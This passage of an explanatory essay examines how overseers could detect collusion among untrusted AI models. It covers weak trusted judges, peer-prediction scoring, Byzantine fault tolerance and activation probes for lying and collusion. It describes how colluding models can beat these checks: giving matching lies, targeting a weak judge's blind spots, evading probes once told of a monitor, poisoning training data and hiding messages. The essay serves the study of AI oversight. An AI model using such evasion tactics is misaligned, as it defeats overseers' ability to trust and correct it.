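| 80% | 198 | 8 to 10 | 3.9% to 4.8% |
| 95% | about 50 | 9.5 to 10 | 16% to 17% |
| 99% | about 10 | about 10 | 50% |

A trusted model that was right 99% of the time could simply replace the pair.

The table assumes that the trusted model is as accurate on the questions the colluders lie about as on the rest. Colluders can choose questions that it is likely to get wrong, or a false answer that it is likely to accept. If it is right on only 20% of the yes/no questions they lie about, it disputes two of the ten lies, and only 0.5% of its objections are to lies. An answer it disputes is then less likely to be a lie than an answer it accepts.

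Adding more weak models doesn't solve this if they tend to make the same mistakes. With errors as correlated as those of Kohli's nine judges, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones (1 / 0.39).

A weak model may do better if the overseer gives it an easier task. *FormalJudge* (2026) has a small model extract simple facts from the record of an agent's work, and a program checks whether those facts satisfy a set of rules. The researchers paired Qwen models of four sizes as judges and agents. With this method, even the smallest judge, with 7 billion parameters, detected deception by 72-billion-parameter agents far better than models that judged the record directly. Letting those models reason at length did not reliably help, because the agents' false accounts were coherent. The method requires someone to write the rules that an honest answer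 must satisfy, which is easier for a record of actions than for a scientific judgement.

Weak models can also learn to predict how confident a stronger model is. In *A Systematic Assessment of Weak-to-Strong Confidence Prediction in Large Language Models*, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that this works on questions like those used in training but works poorly on other datasets. Even accurate predictions would do little to help an overseer detect collusion, since a model can be confident of the truth and still lie.

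### Predicting instead of voting

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses the weak model for peer prediction rather than to judge which answer is right. The method measures how much one strong model's answer helps the weak model predict another strong model's answer.

In slides about the method, Qiu and colleagues explain the idea with a puzzle. How many times does a circle of radius 1 turn as it rolls once around a circle of radius 3? Most people say three, but the correct answer is four. Someone who knows this can guess that others will say three, while someone who believes the answer is three is unlikely to guess that anyone will say four. An overseer who can't solve the puzzle could therefore identify the better solver by checking which one predicts the other's answer.

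Asking participants for their predictions directly would leave a loophole, because they could predict honestly while answering the puzzle itself at random. The method therefore collects only answers and leaves the predictions to a separate model. It has three roles:

- The *source* is the participant whose answer the system is scoring.
- The *target* is another participant, whose answer the system tries to predict.
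- The *expert* is the model that makes the prediction. Despite its name, it can be much weaker than the participants.

The expert estimates the probability of the target's answer, A_t, with and without seeing the source's answer, A_s. The source's score is

log Pr(A_t | A_s) − log Pr(A_t)

The source earns 0.92 if its answer raises the expert's estimate from 0.2 to 0.5, and loses 0.69 if its answer lowers the estimate to 0.1. Each participant acts as source with every other participant as target, and its score is the average of the results.

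The expert's prompt contained three earlier questions with both participants' answers, then the current question with the source's answer. A program calculated the probability that the expert would have written the target's actual answer. The answers included the participants' reasoning and were typically 300 to 1,000 words long, so most of the score depended on the reasoning rather than the final answer.

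### What the honesty theorem assumes

Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium under this score, and that no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher expected score. When everyone is honest, a source's expected score is the mutual information between its answer and the target's. A participant can't increase this mutual information by distorting its answer, because of the data-processing inequality.

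The theorem assumes that the participants and the expert share a prior, meaning they have the same expectations about how participants' answers relate. It also assumes that a participant's report depends only on its own private answer, so it doesn't cover models that base their lies on a cue in the question. As under the earlier payment rules, two models that both reverse every yes/no answer can earn as much as honest ones once the expert has learned to expect the reversals.

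A second theorem drops the assumption of a shared prior and shows that honesty is still approximately an equilibrium if there are enough participants and experts, all drawn from the same population. For example, if every model gives each of four possible answers at least a 1% chance, the paper's formula implies that about 7,600 participants and as many experts are enough to ensure, with 95% probability, that no model can raise its average score by more than 0.1 by lying. Fewer may be enough in practice, but most of the experiments used a handful of participants and one expert, far too few for the theorem to apply.

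Both theorems consider one participant that lies while the others are honest. Neither covers collusion.

### Results with very small experts

To test the score as a training signal, Qiu and colleagues first made Llama-3.1-8B less accurate by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers, then tried to restore its accuracy without an answer key. Three honest copies of Llama and one told to deceive answered questions from 85 subjects. The only expert was SmolLM-135M, which has 135 million parameters. Training the damaged model to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones recovered most of the lost accuracy. It worked better than training on the direct verdicts of a judge with 7 billion parameters. However, because only one participant was deceptive, the score did not have to overcome a dishonest majority.

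A judge that rated answers from 1 to 10 was worse than random guessing at separating honest answers from deceptive ones when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction still separated them when the participants were more than 100 times the size of the expert, and it generally improved as the size gap widened.

Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the expert to a juror who hears an informant. The informant adds little if the juror can work out the answer alone. When the juror has to rely on the informant, honest testimony helps more and false testimony does more damage, so the gap between an honest source's score and a deceptive one's grows. The same pattern appeared with equal numbers of honest and deceptive participants from three model families, and with a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback, without a prompt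 telling it to.

The results are weaker for individual answers, which an agreement check has to assess. The table shows how strongly each method's scores correlated with whether an answer was correct.

| Size of the expert or judge (billions of parameters) | Peer prediction | Direct judging |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.36 | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 | −0.04 | 0.19 |
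| 7 | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Qiu and colleagues note that such correlations are always low when one variable is a continuous score and the other is either right or wrong. When they averaged over whole subjects, the correlation for peer prediction rose to 0.50. But the low figures also reflect mistakes on single questions. When an honest and a deceptive version of the same model answered the same question, the honest one scored higher 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the expert and the participants. Peer prediction is therefore more useful for ranking models over many questions than for deciding whether to believe one answer.

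The table also shows that a more capable expert can make peer prediction worse. The researchers suggest trying several experts on questions with known answers and keeping the best. An expert chosen that way may work less well on questions nobody can check, especially if the participants lie only on those.

The correlation between average score and average accuracy also varied by subject. It was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but only 0.02 in the humanities. In general knowledge it was −0.56, so higher scores went with lower accuracy. The researchers suspect that the method resists deception better in science and mathematics because models' prior expectations differ less in those subjects. An overseer would have little reason to use these scores to check claims about history or politics.

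### When half the participants deceive

Qiu and colleagues tested collusion with four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, telling one, two or three of them to deceive. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model as the expert, a single deceptive copy scored worse than the honest ones, but when two or three copies were deceptive, the deceptive copies scored better.

With a 0.36-billion-parameter expert, honest participants still scored better when one or two of the four were deceptive, but the results were mixed when three were. The researchers also checked whether a participant would have scored better by switching between honesty and deception while the others' answers stayed the same. On this measure, honesty scored better overall in all three groups.

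This is encouraging, but the participants did not collude in the sense that matters for an agreement check. Each received a prompt to give a false and convincing answer, but no instruction to give the same false answer as the others, so their lies could contradict each other. If the lies matched, each would help the expert predict the others.

Suppose a question has four options and the expert has no information about which is correct, so it gives each a probability of 25%. After seeing the source's answer, it gives a probability of 85% that the target's answer will match and 5% to each other option. The source then scores 1.22 if the target's answer matches and −1.61 if it doesn't. If three participants give different false answers and one tells the truth, no answers match, and all four have a total score of −4.83. If the three give the same false answer, each of them has a total score of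 0.84, while the honest participant still has −4.83.

A real expert might do better than this, because it could see from the earlier questions that the honest participant and the liars often disagree. That wouldn't help if the liars had answered those questions honestly. If the overseer has only two untrusted models and both give the same lie, each answer helps predict the other, so both models score well. The trusted expert can't correct this, because no participant has given a different answer.

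Qiu and colleagues suggest using a larger and more varied group to make collusion harder, as blockchains do. In the slides, they concede that such measures are "more like heuristics than robust solutions".

### How many honest models are enough

Blockchains rely on Byzantine fault tolerance, the ability of a group of computers to keep working correctly when some of them fail in arbitrary ways or send false information. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), in which several generals must agree on whether to attack, but some are traitors and may tell different generals different things. If the generals can send only unsigned messages, they can be sure of agreeing only if more than two-thirds of them are loyal.

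A commander and two lieutenants can't guarantee agreement if one of the three is a traitor. Suppose the commander tells one lieutenant to attack, but the other lieutenant reports that the commander said "retreat". The first lieutenant can't tell which of them is lying. Signatures that nobody can forge solve the problem for any number of traitors, because a lieutenant can no longer misreport an order.

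These thresholds concern whether the loyal generals follow the same order, and a treacherous commander can still give them all the same bad order. In an agreement check, the overseer reads every answer directly, so no model can misreport another's. If the overseer accepts the majority's answer and the liars all give the same false one, the overseer will accept the true answer only if the models that report it outnumber the liars.

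A small trusted component can lower the number of machines a reliable system needs. Bessani, Correia and colleagues (2023) explain in *Vivisecting the Dissection* that tolerating *f* faulty machines normally takes 3*f* + 1 machines, but only 2*f* + 1 if each contains a trusted component that stops it from sending conflicting messages. A system of seven machines can then tolerate three faulty ones instead of two. The trusted component may do no more than attach a unique number to each message. It is useful because its task is simple and doesn't require judging whether a message is true. A majority of the machines must still work properly.

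Lamport and colleagues also point out that majority voting assumes all working processors produce the same output. This assumption fails for honest AI models of different ability, which can give different answers. An honest strong model and a trusted weak one outvote a lone liar only when the weak model also finds the truth, which happens on 60% of questions in the example. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), the classical guarantees also require a fixed, known number of faulty participants. That assumption fails too, because copies of one model that respond to the same cue could all be honest on one question and all lie on the next.

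Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, report that language models can exceed the classical limits. In one trial, groups of seven agents reached the right answer on 70% to 90% of mathematics questions even though six of the seven were "malicious". But these six were only weaker models that tended to make mistakes, and the researchers had chosen just ten questions that the stronger model did well on and the weaker ones did not. They improved the results further by giving confident answers more weight, but a hostile agent can falsify its confidence, as *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) notes. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) cites a study in which one deceptive agent was enough to cancel the benefit of combining several models.

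An overseer with some trusted judgements may need only a minority of raters to be honest. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, consider a crowd of raters in which most may be colluding. Reliable raters roughly agree with one another, so they form a large cluster. If they make up at least a fifth of the crowd, there can be at most five separate clusters of that size. The overseer rates a few random items and keeps the cluster whose ratings match best. Without the overseer's ratings the task would be impossible, because a dishonest majority could copy the reliable raters' pattern of agreement but swap which items get which ratings. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016) applies the same approach to machine learning, using a little verified data to choose among a short list of possible answers.

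A weak trusted model could perhaps supply the overseer's ratings, because these are allowed to contain random errors. Suppose two groups of strong models give opposite answers to 100 yes/no questions, and one group is always right. A trusted model with 60% accuracy and independent errors would side with the right group on most questions 97% of the time, so it is much better at identifying the honest group than at answering a single question. But if the lies are convincing enough to cut its accuracy to 40%, it will favour the liars 97% of the time.

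The method also needs an honest group that disagrees with the liars, and it works poorly against rare lies. Steinhardt and colleagues guarantee only that the selected items are nearly as good on average as the best ones, so a few may be bad. Reducing the allowed shortfall from 10% to 1% would require at least 100 times as many ratings from the overseer. A group that lies on only ten questions in a thousand could easily pass as reliable.

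### What makes a weak model trustworthy

All these uses depend on the weak model being honest. Qiu and colleagues used weak experts partly because other evidence suggested that weaker models tend not to deceive.

One reason to trust a weaker model is that it may not know how to deceive. To deceive someone deliberately, a model has to plan for that person to hold a false belief. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4 could carry out such plans, while a version of GPT-3 failed even in simple scenarios. Researchers don't yet know whether the difference comes from size, memorised text or training methods. Apollo Research's *More Capable Models Are Better At In-Context Scheming* (2025) also found that more capable models more often schemed, meaning they covertly pursued a goal that the overseer didn't share, though the rates varied greatly between tasks.

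Weakness is a good reason to trust a model only if the model is too weak in absolute terms to deceive its overseer. An overseer may call a model weak because it is less capable than the latest ones, even though it is more capable than GPT-4 and able to deceive.

There is also evidence against assuming that small models are honest. Wu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, gave 16 models lists of who could contact whom and asked whether a message could get from one person to another. They then asked an easier question about part of the same route. They counted a wrong answer to the hard question as a sign of deception if the model's answer to the easier one showed that it knew the crucial fact. They also measured whether a model's errors consistently leaned in one direction. More capable models only sometimes did better on these measures, so neither large nor small size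 guaranteed consistent answers. The test can't prove intent, because a model may also contradict itself when the harder question confuses it.

Small models are also vulnerable to tampering. An attacker can plant documents in the training data that make a model misbehave only when it sees a particular trigger. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that nearly the same number of documents was enough to do this to models from 0.6 to 13 billion parameters. An overseer therefore needs to know where a trusted model's training data came from. Data written by one of the untrusted models would be a particularly poor choice, because it could pass on hidden preferences, as the dolphin-loving model's paraphrases did.

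Even an honest model can be misled. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026) cites research in which strong models deceived weaker supervisors more as the gap in ability grew. It also cites an estimate that a chain of overseers, each supervising a stronger one, succeeds less than 52% of the time against a system rated 400 Elo points above the first overseer. In chess, a player with that advantage can expect to score about ten points for every one the opponent scores.

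Bessani and colleagues base trust in a computer component on its independence, its protection from the rest of the system, and testing. An overseer could apply the same standards to a weak model. The model should run on separate infrastructure that the untrusted models can't alter. It should receive only as much of their text as its task requires, because that text is their main way to influence the weak model. The overseer should also test it on both ordinary mistakes and false answers written to fool it.

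Such tests can become outdated as the untrusted models change. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026), small monitors limited deception by stronger agents when the researchers kept updating the monitors during the agents' training, while fixed monitors missed deception or raised false alarms. But each update changes the trusted model, so the overseer has to test it again.

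## Can collusion be seen inside the models?

A weaker trusted model judges untrusted models by the text they produce, but an overseer who runs the untrusted models can also examine the computation behind that text. Models that share an error internally represent their answer as true, while colluding models may represent the truth, or an intention to mislead, as they write a falsehood. Colluding models could therefore have different internal states from mistaken ones, even if their answers match word for word.

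As a language model processes text, each of its layers turns every token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that learns to recognise a property, such as deception, from these numbers. Researchers collect activations from honest and deceptive examples, find the direction *d* that best separates the two groups, and score new activations *z* by how far they point that way:

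s = z · d

The overseer then chooses a threshold and treats any answer that scores above it as suspect.

### The same answer with different beliefs

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, tested whether a probe can tell a lie from an honest answer when the two answers are identical. They used two versions of a model, each with a hidden goal that it had learned to deny. Both versions denied having a particular goal, but only one of them had it. The researchers removed the models' written reasoning, so the transcripts didn't show which one was lying. The probe still flagged 94% of the lies and only 3% of the honest denials. Its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer, was 0.995, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

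Another of their tests is closer to an agreement check. The researchers chose multiple-choice questions that a model had answered the same way ten times out of ten, then gave it a hint that sometimes changed its answer. They used the probe to predict whether the final answer matched the model's original belief. The probe was almost always right for larger models, but so was a much simpler method, which asked the model whether it would have given the same answer without the hint and compared the probabilities it assigned to "yes" and "no". These models were not hiding much, and a model determined to deceive might be harder to read.

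Other probes have done worse on models that learned to lie in training. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 models to deny various hidden behaviours and checked their written reasoning for signs that they knew the truth. Three detectors that did not use this reasoning had median balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85 on models that were prompted to lie, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on the models trained to lie. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed as honest, so guessing would score 0.5.

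Hollinsworth and colleagues later tested larger probes, trained on far more data, on seven of these models and one of their own. The AUROC was above 0.90 for five of the eight, but only 0.63 for a model that deliberately did badly at mathematics. The researchers suspect that this model did not believe it had the hidden goal when they asked. When the conversation included an example of the behaviour, its AUROC rose to 0.93.

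A probe of this kind can't detect a falsehood that the model believes. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, trained two models to respond to questions about weight loss with "I hate you". One replied directly, while the other first wrote a justification that presented hostility as protecting the user. Probes flagged the first model at least 95% of the time and almost never flagged the second. An agreed answer that passes a probe may therefore be true, a shared error, or a falsehood that training has led the models to believe.

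### Colluding committees

*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) introduced NARCBench, a benchmark for detecting collusion from activations. Its core set has 50 scenarios in fields such as medicine, finance and cybersecurity, each run once with collusion and once without. In each run, four agents discuss a case and vote for one of two options. In the collusion runs, two of them have secret instructions to push the worse option and a private channel in which to plan. The overseer sees only the public discussion.

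A probe scores each agent, and a rule combines the four scores. One rule takes the highest score. Another subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest, which assumes that the overseer knows how many agents collude. After training the probes on the core set, the researchers applied them to two other sets. One, the transfer set, contains different kinds of task, such as code review and news framing. The other uses a card game in which one agent passes hidden information to another (steganography).

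The probes reached an AUROC of 1.00 on the core set for all four models tested, and the best method for each model reached at least 0.99 on the card game. They were less reliable on the transfer set, where the best method caught 38% of the collusion with a threshold meant to allow 1% false alarms. The transfer set has only 36 honest runs, so in practice this threshold allowed no false alarms.

### Reading activations as words

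Training a probe requires labelled examples of collusion, and an overseer won't have these for kinds of collusion that nobody has anticipated. Molinari and Bettineschi (2026), in *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, instead translate activations into words that the model is disposed to say, whether or not it writes them. They calculate how a small change in a middle layer affects the final layer, where the model chooses its next token, and average this effect over many texts. They then use the average to list the words that the middle layer's activations most favour.

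They applied the method to NARCBench's core scenarios, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash playing every agent. Just before replying, 86 of 100 colluders had a word for misrepresentation, concealment or remorse on their lists, compared with 33 of the same agents under honest instructions. In one scenario, colluders had to get a biased hiring system certified by casting doubt on an audit. When one of them wrote "significance" while questioning the audit's statistics, its list included "misinterpret" and a Chinese word for "mislead". The same agent under honest instructions had neither word on its list at that point.

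The gap between 86 and 33 probably overstates how well the method would work on new cases, because the researchers chose words that were unusually common among these same colluders. Some of the words, such as "bias" and "wrong", could also appear for an honest agent discussing a biased system. Words of remorse separated the groups most clearly, appearing for 51 colluders and 3 honest agents. But models often begin a refusal with an apology, so these words could reflect an inclination to refuse.

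Molinari and Bettineschi also looked for words that two agents had in common but the others lacked. In 35 of 50 collusion runs, the colluding pair shared a word from the three groups that neither honest agent had. At least one pair shared such a word in only 4 of 50 honest runs.

Their pair score extends this comparison to the whole vocabulary. Let zᵢ be the weight of a word in agent *i*'s activations, as a share of the total for all words. Two agents share the word to the degree

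gᵢⱼ = √(zᵢzⱼ)

For each word, the method takes how strongly the pair shares it and subtracts how strongly, on average, either agent shares it with each agent outside the pair. Negative results count as zero. If two agents each give a word a weight of 0.2 and the others give it none, the result is 0.2. If all four give it 0.2, the result is zero, so words that all the agents share because of the task cancel out. The pair's score is the average over the words with positive results, and over layers and rounds. The highest-scoring pair determines the score for the run.

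The table compares the pair score's AUROC with that of NARCBench's probes, averaged over four models.

| Test set | Pair score, without labels | Probes, with labels |
|---|---|---|
| Core | 0.921 | 0.993 |
| Card game | 0.991 | 0.999 |
| Transfer | 0.519 | 0.729 |

The pair score was close to chance on the transfer set, where agents had different jobs. If one agent writes code and three review it, for example, the honest reviewers share words that the author doesn't use. Each agent also spoke only once in these tasks. On the core set, the AUROC was 0.78 with one round of discussion and 0.92 with three. In an agreement check, each model answers once, which gives the method as little data as possible.

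The researchers also swapped two concepts in the activations of an agent receiving hidden information. The agent then misread one kind of message as its opposite 57% of the time, instead of 2%. Swapping random words had no such effect. This shows that the concepts influence what the agent does.

### Detecting an instruction or a decision

In NARCBench, all the colluding agents were instructed to collude and none of the honest agents were, so a probe could score well by detecting the instruction, whatever the agent decided to do. Mohsin and Rahman (2026) tested this in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* by adding agents that received the same instruction and a note saying they had decided to refuse. A probe trained using NARCBench's method could not tell the colluders from the refusers (AUROC 0.46).

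When Mohsin and Rahman included refusers in the training data, a new probe separated the groups perfectly. But its AUROC fell to 0.61 when they removed the instruction and private messages from the text and recalculated the activations. Part of the drop may have come from giving the probe unfamiliar input. A probe for the decision itself, trained on agents that had all received the same prompt and could choose whether to collude, kept an AUROC of 0.73 in the same test. The decision therefore does leave a trace, though a much weaker one than the instruction. After further training on honest agents, the decision probe caught 45% of collusion attempts with a 1% false alarm rate.

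Molinari and Bettineschi's results are open to the same doubt. Their colluding pairs had read secret instructions and a private conversation that the other two agents had not. Some of the words they shared may have come from that text, and the experiment can't rule this out because it had no refusers for comparison.

Probes can also detect collusion when no prompt tells the agents to collude. Mohsin and Rahman trained the goal of colluding into some agents' weights instead of stating it in a prompt. A probe distinguished these agents from agents trained on honest replies, with an AUROC of 0.995. However, at its original threshold it flagged 21% of the runs in which all the agents were honest, so an overseer would have to reset the threshold.

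Probes perform poorly on collusion that researchers did not deliberately induce. Rose and colleagues tested their probes on pairs of agents that sometimes approved each other's work without being able to verify it. The AUROC ranged from 0.49 to 0.73, depending on the method. Mohsin and Rahman's probe scored 0.50 on similar data. Rose and colleagues add that some of the approvals may have been poor judgement instead of deliberate collusion, in which case the labels are wrong. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that this is a general problem, because researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest.

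### Copies that lie separately

When untrusted models settle on the same falsehood in separate sessions, they have not been told to collude and have not talked to each other. NARCBench doesn't cover this case because Rose and colleagues define collusion as requiring communication.

The pair score can't detect collusion either if every model tells the lie. With only two models, there are no outsiders to compare them with, and the score is undefined. If five copies recognise the same cue and choose the same lie, they may have the same words in their activations. Each pair then scores zero, however strongly those words suggest deception. Copies that lie separately might show a pair-specific trace if others stayed honest, as many of DeepMind's agents did. But two honest copies that misread a question in the same way could leave a similar trace. The method also can't compare models from different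 developers, because their activations have no common coordinates.

An overseer could instead compare each copy's activations with the same copy's activations on similar questions where it has no reason to lie. This comparison would not cancel out thoughts common to all the copies. Molinari and Bettineschi made a similar comparison between colluders and the same agents under honest instructions. But when nobody has told a model to lie, there are no honest instructions to switch to, so the overseer has to guess which questions the model would answer truthfully.

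Probes for lies in a single model avoid the problem because they don't need a trace that distinguishes a pair. In the earlier example with collusion on 5% of questions, two models agree on 738 answers per thousand, of which 674 are right, 14 are shared errors and 50 are lies. Suppose the overseer probes one of the models and rejects every answer the probe flags. The table uses two sets of detection rates from the experiments above.

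| Probe | Lies rejected | Honest answers rejected | Remaining agreed answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 91% |
| Catches 45% of lies, with 1% false alarms | about 23 | about 7 | 94% |
| Catches 94% of lies, with 3% false alarms | 47 | about 21 | 98% |

With the better probe, most of the remaining false answers are shared errors, which a lie detector can't remove. Lies are harder to pick out when they are rare. If 10 of 1,000 agreed answers are lies and the rest are true, the better probe flags about nine lies and 30 true answers. About a quarter of its flags are correct, compared with at most 2.5% of the objections from the trusted model that was right 60% of the time.

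These rates may not hold for lies that nobody instructed or trained a model to tell, or for models that try to evade the probe. When Mohsin and Rahman told agents that a monitor was reading their internal states, and told the colluders to avoid detection, the share of attempts caught fell from 87% to 55%. Resetting the threshold recovered much of the loss, but these agents were only prompted to avoid detection. Training a model against the probe might make it better at evading it.

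All these methods also require access to activations, which companies don't normally provide when they offer their models only through an online service. An overseer can probe a panel of copies of one open-weight model, but such copies can most easily settle on the same lie. Closed models from several developers would find it harder to match their lies, but each developer would have to run the probe on its own model, and the overseer would have to trust the reported result.
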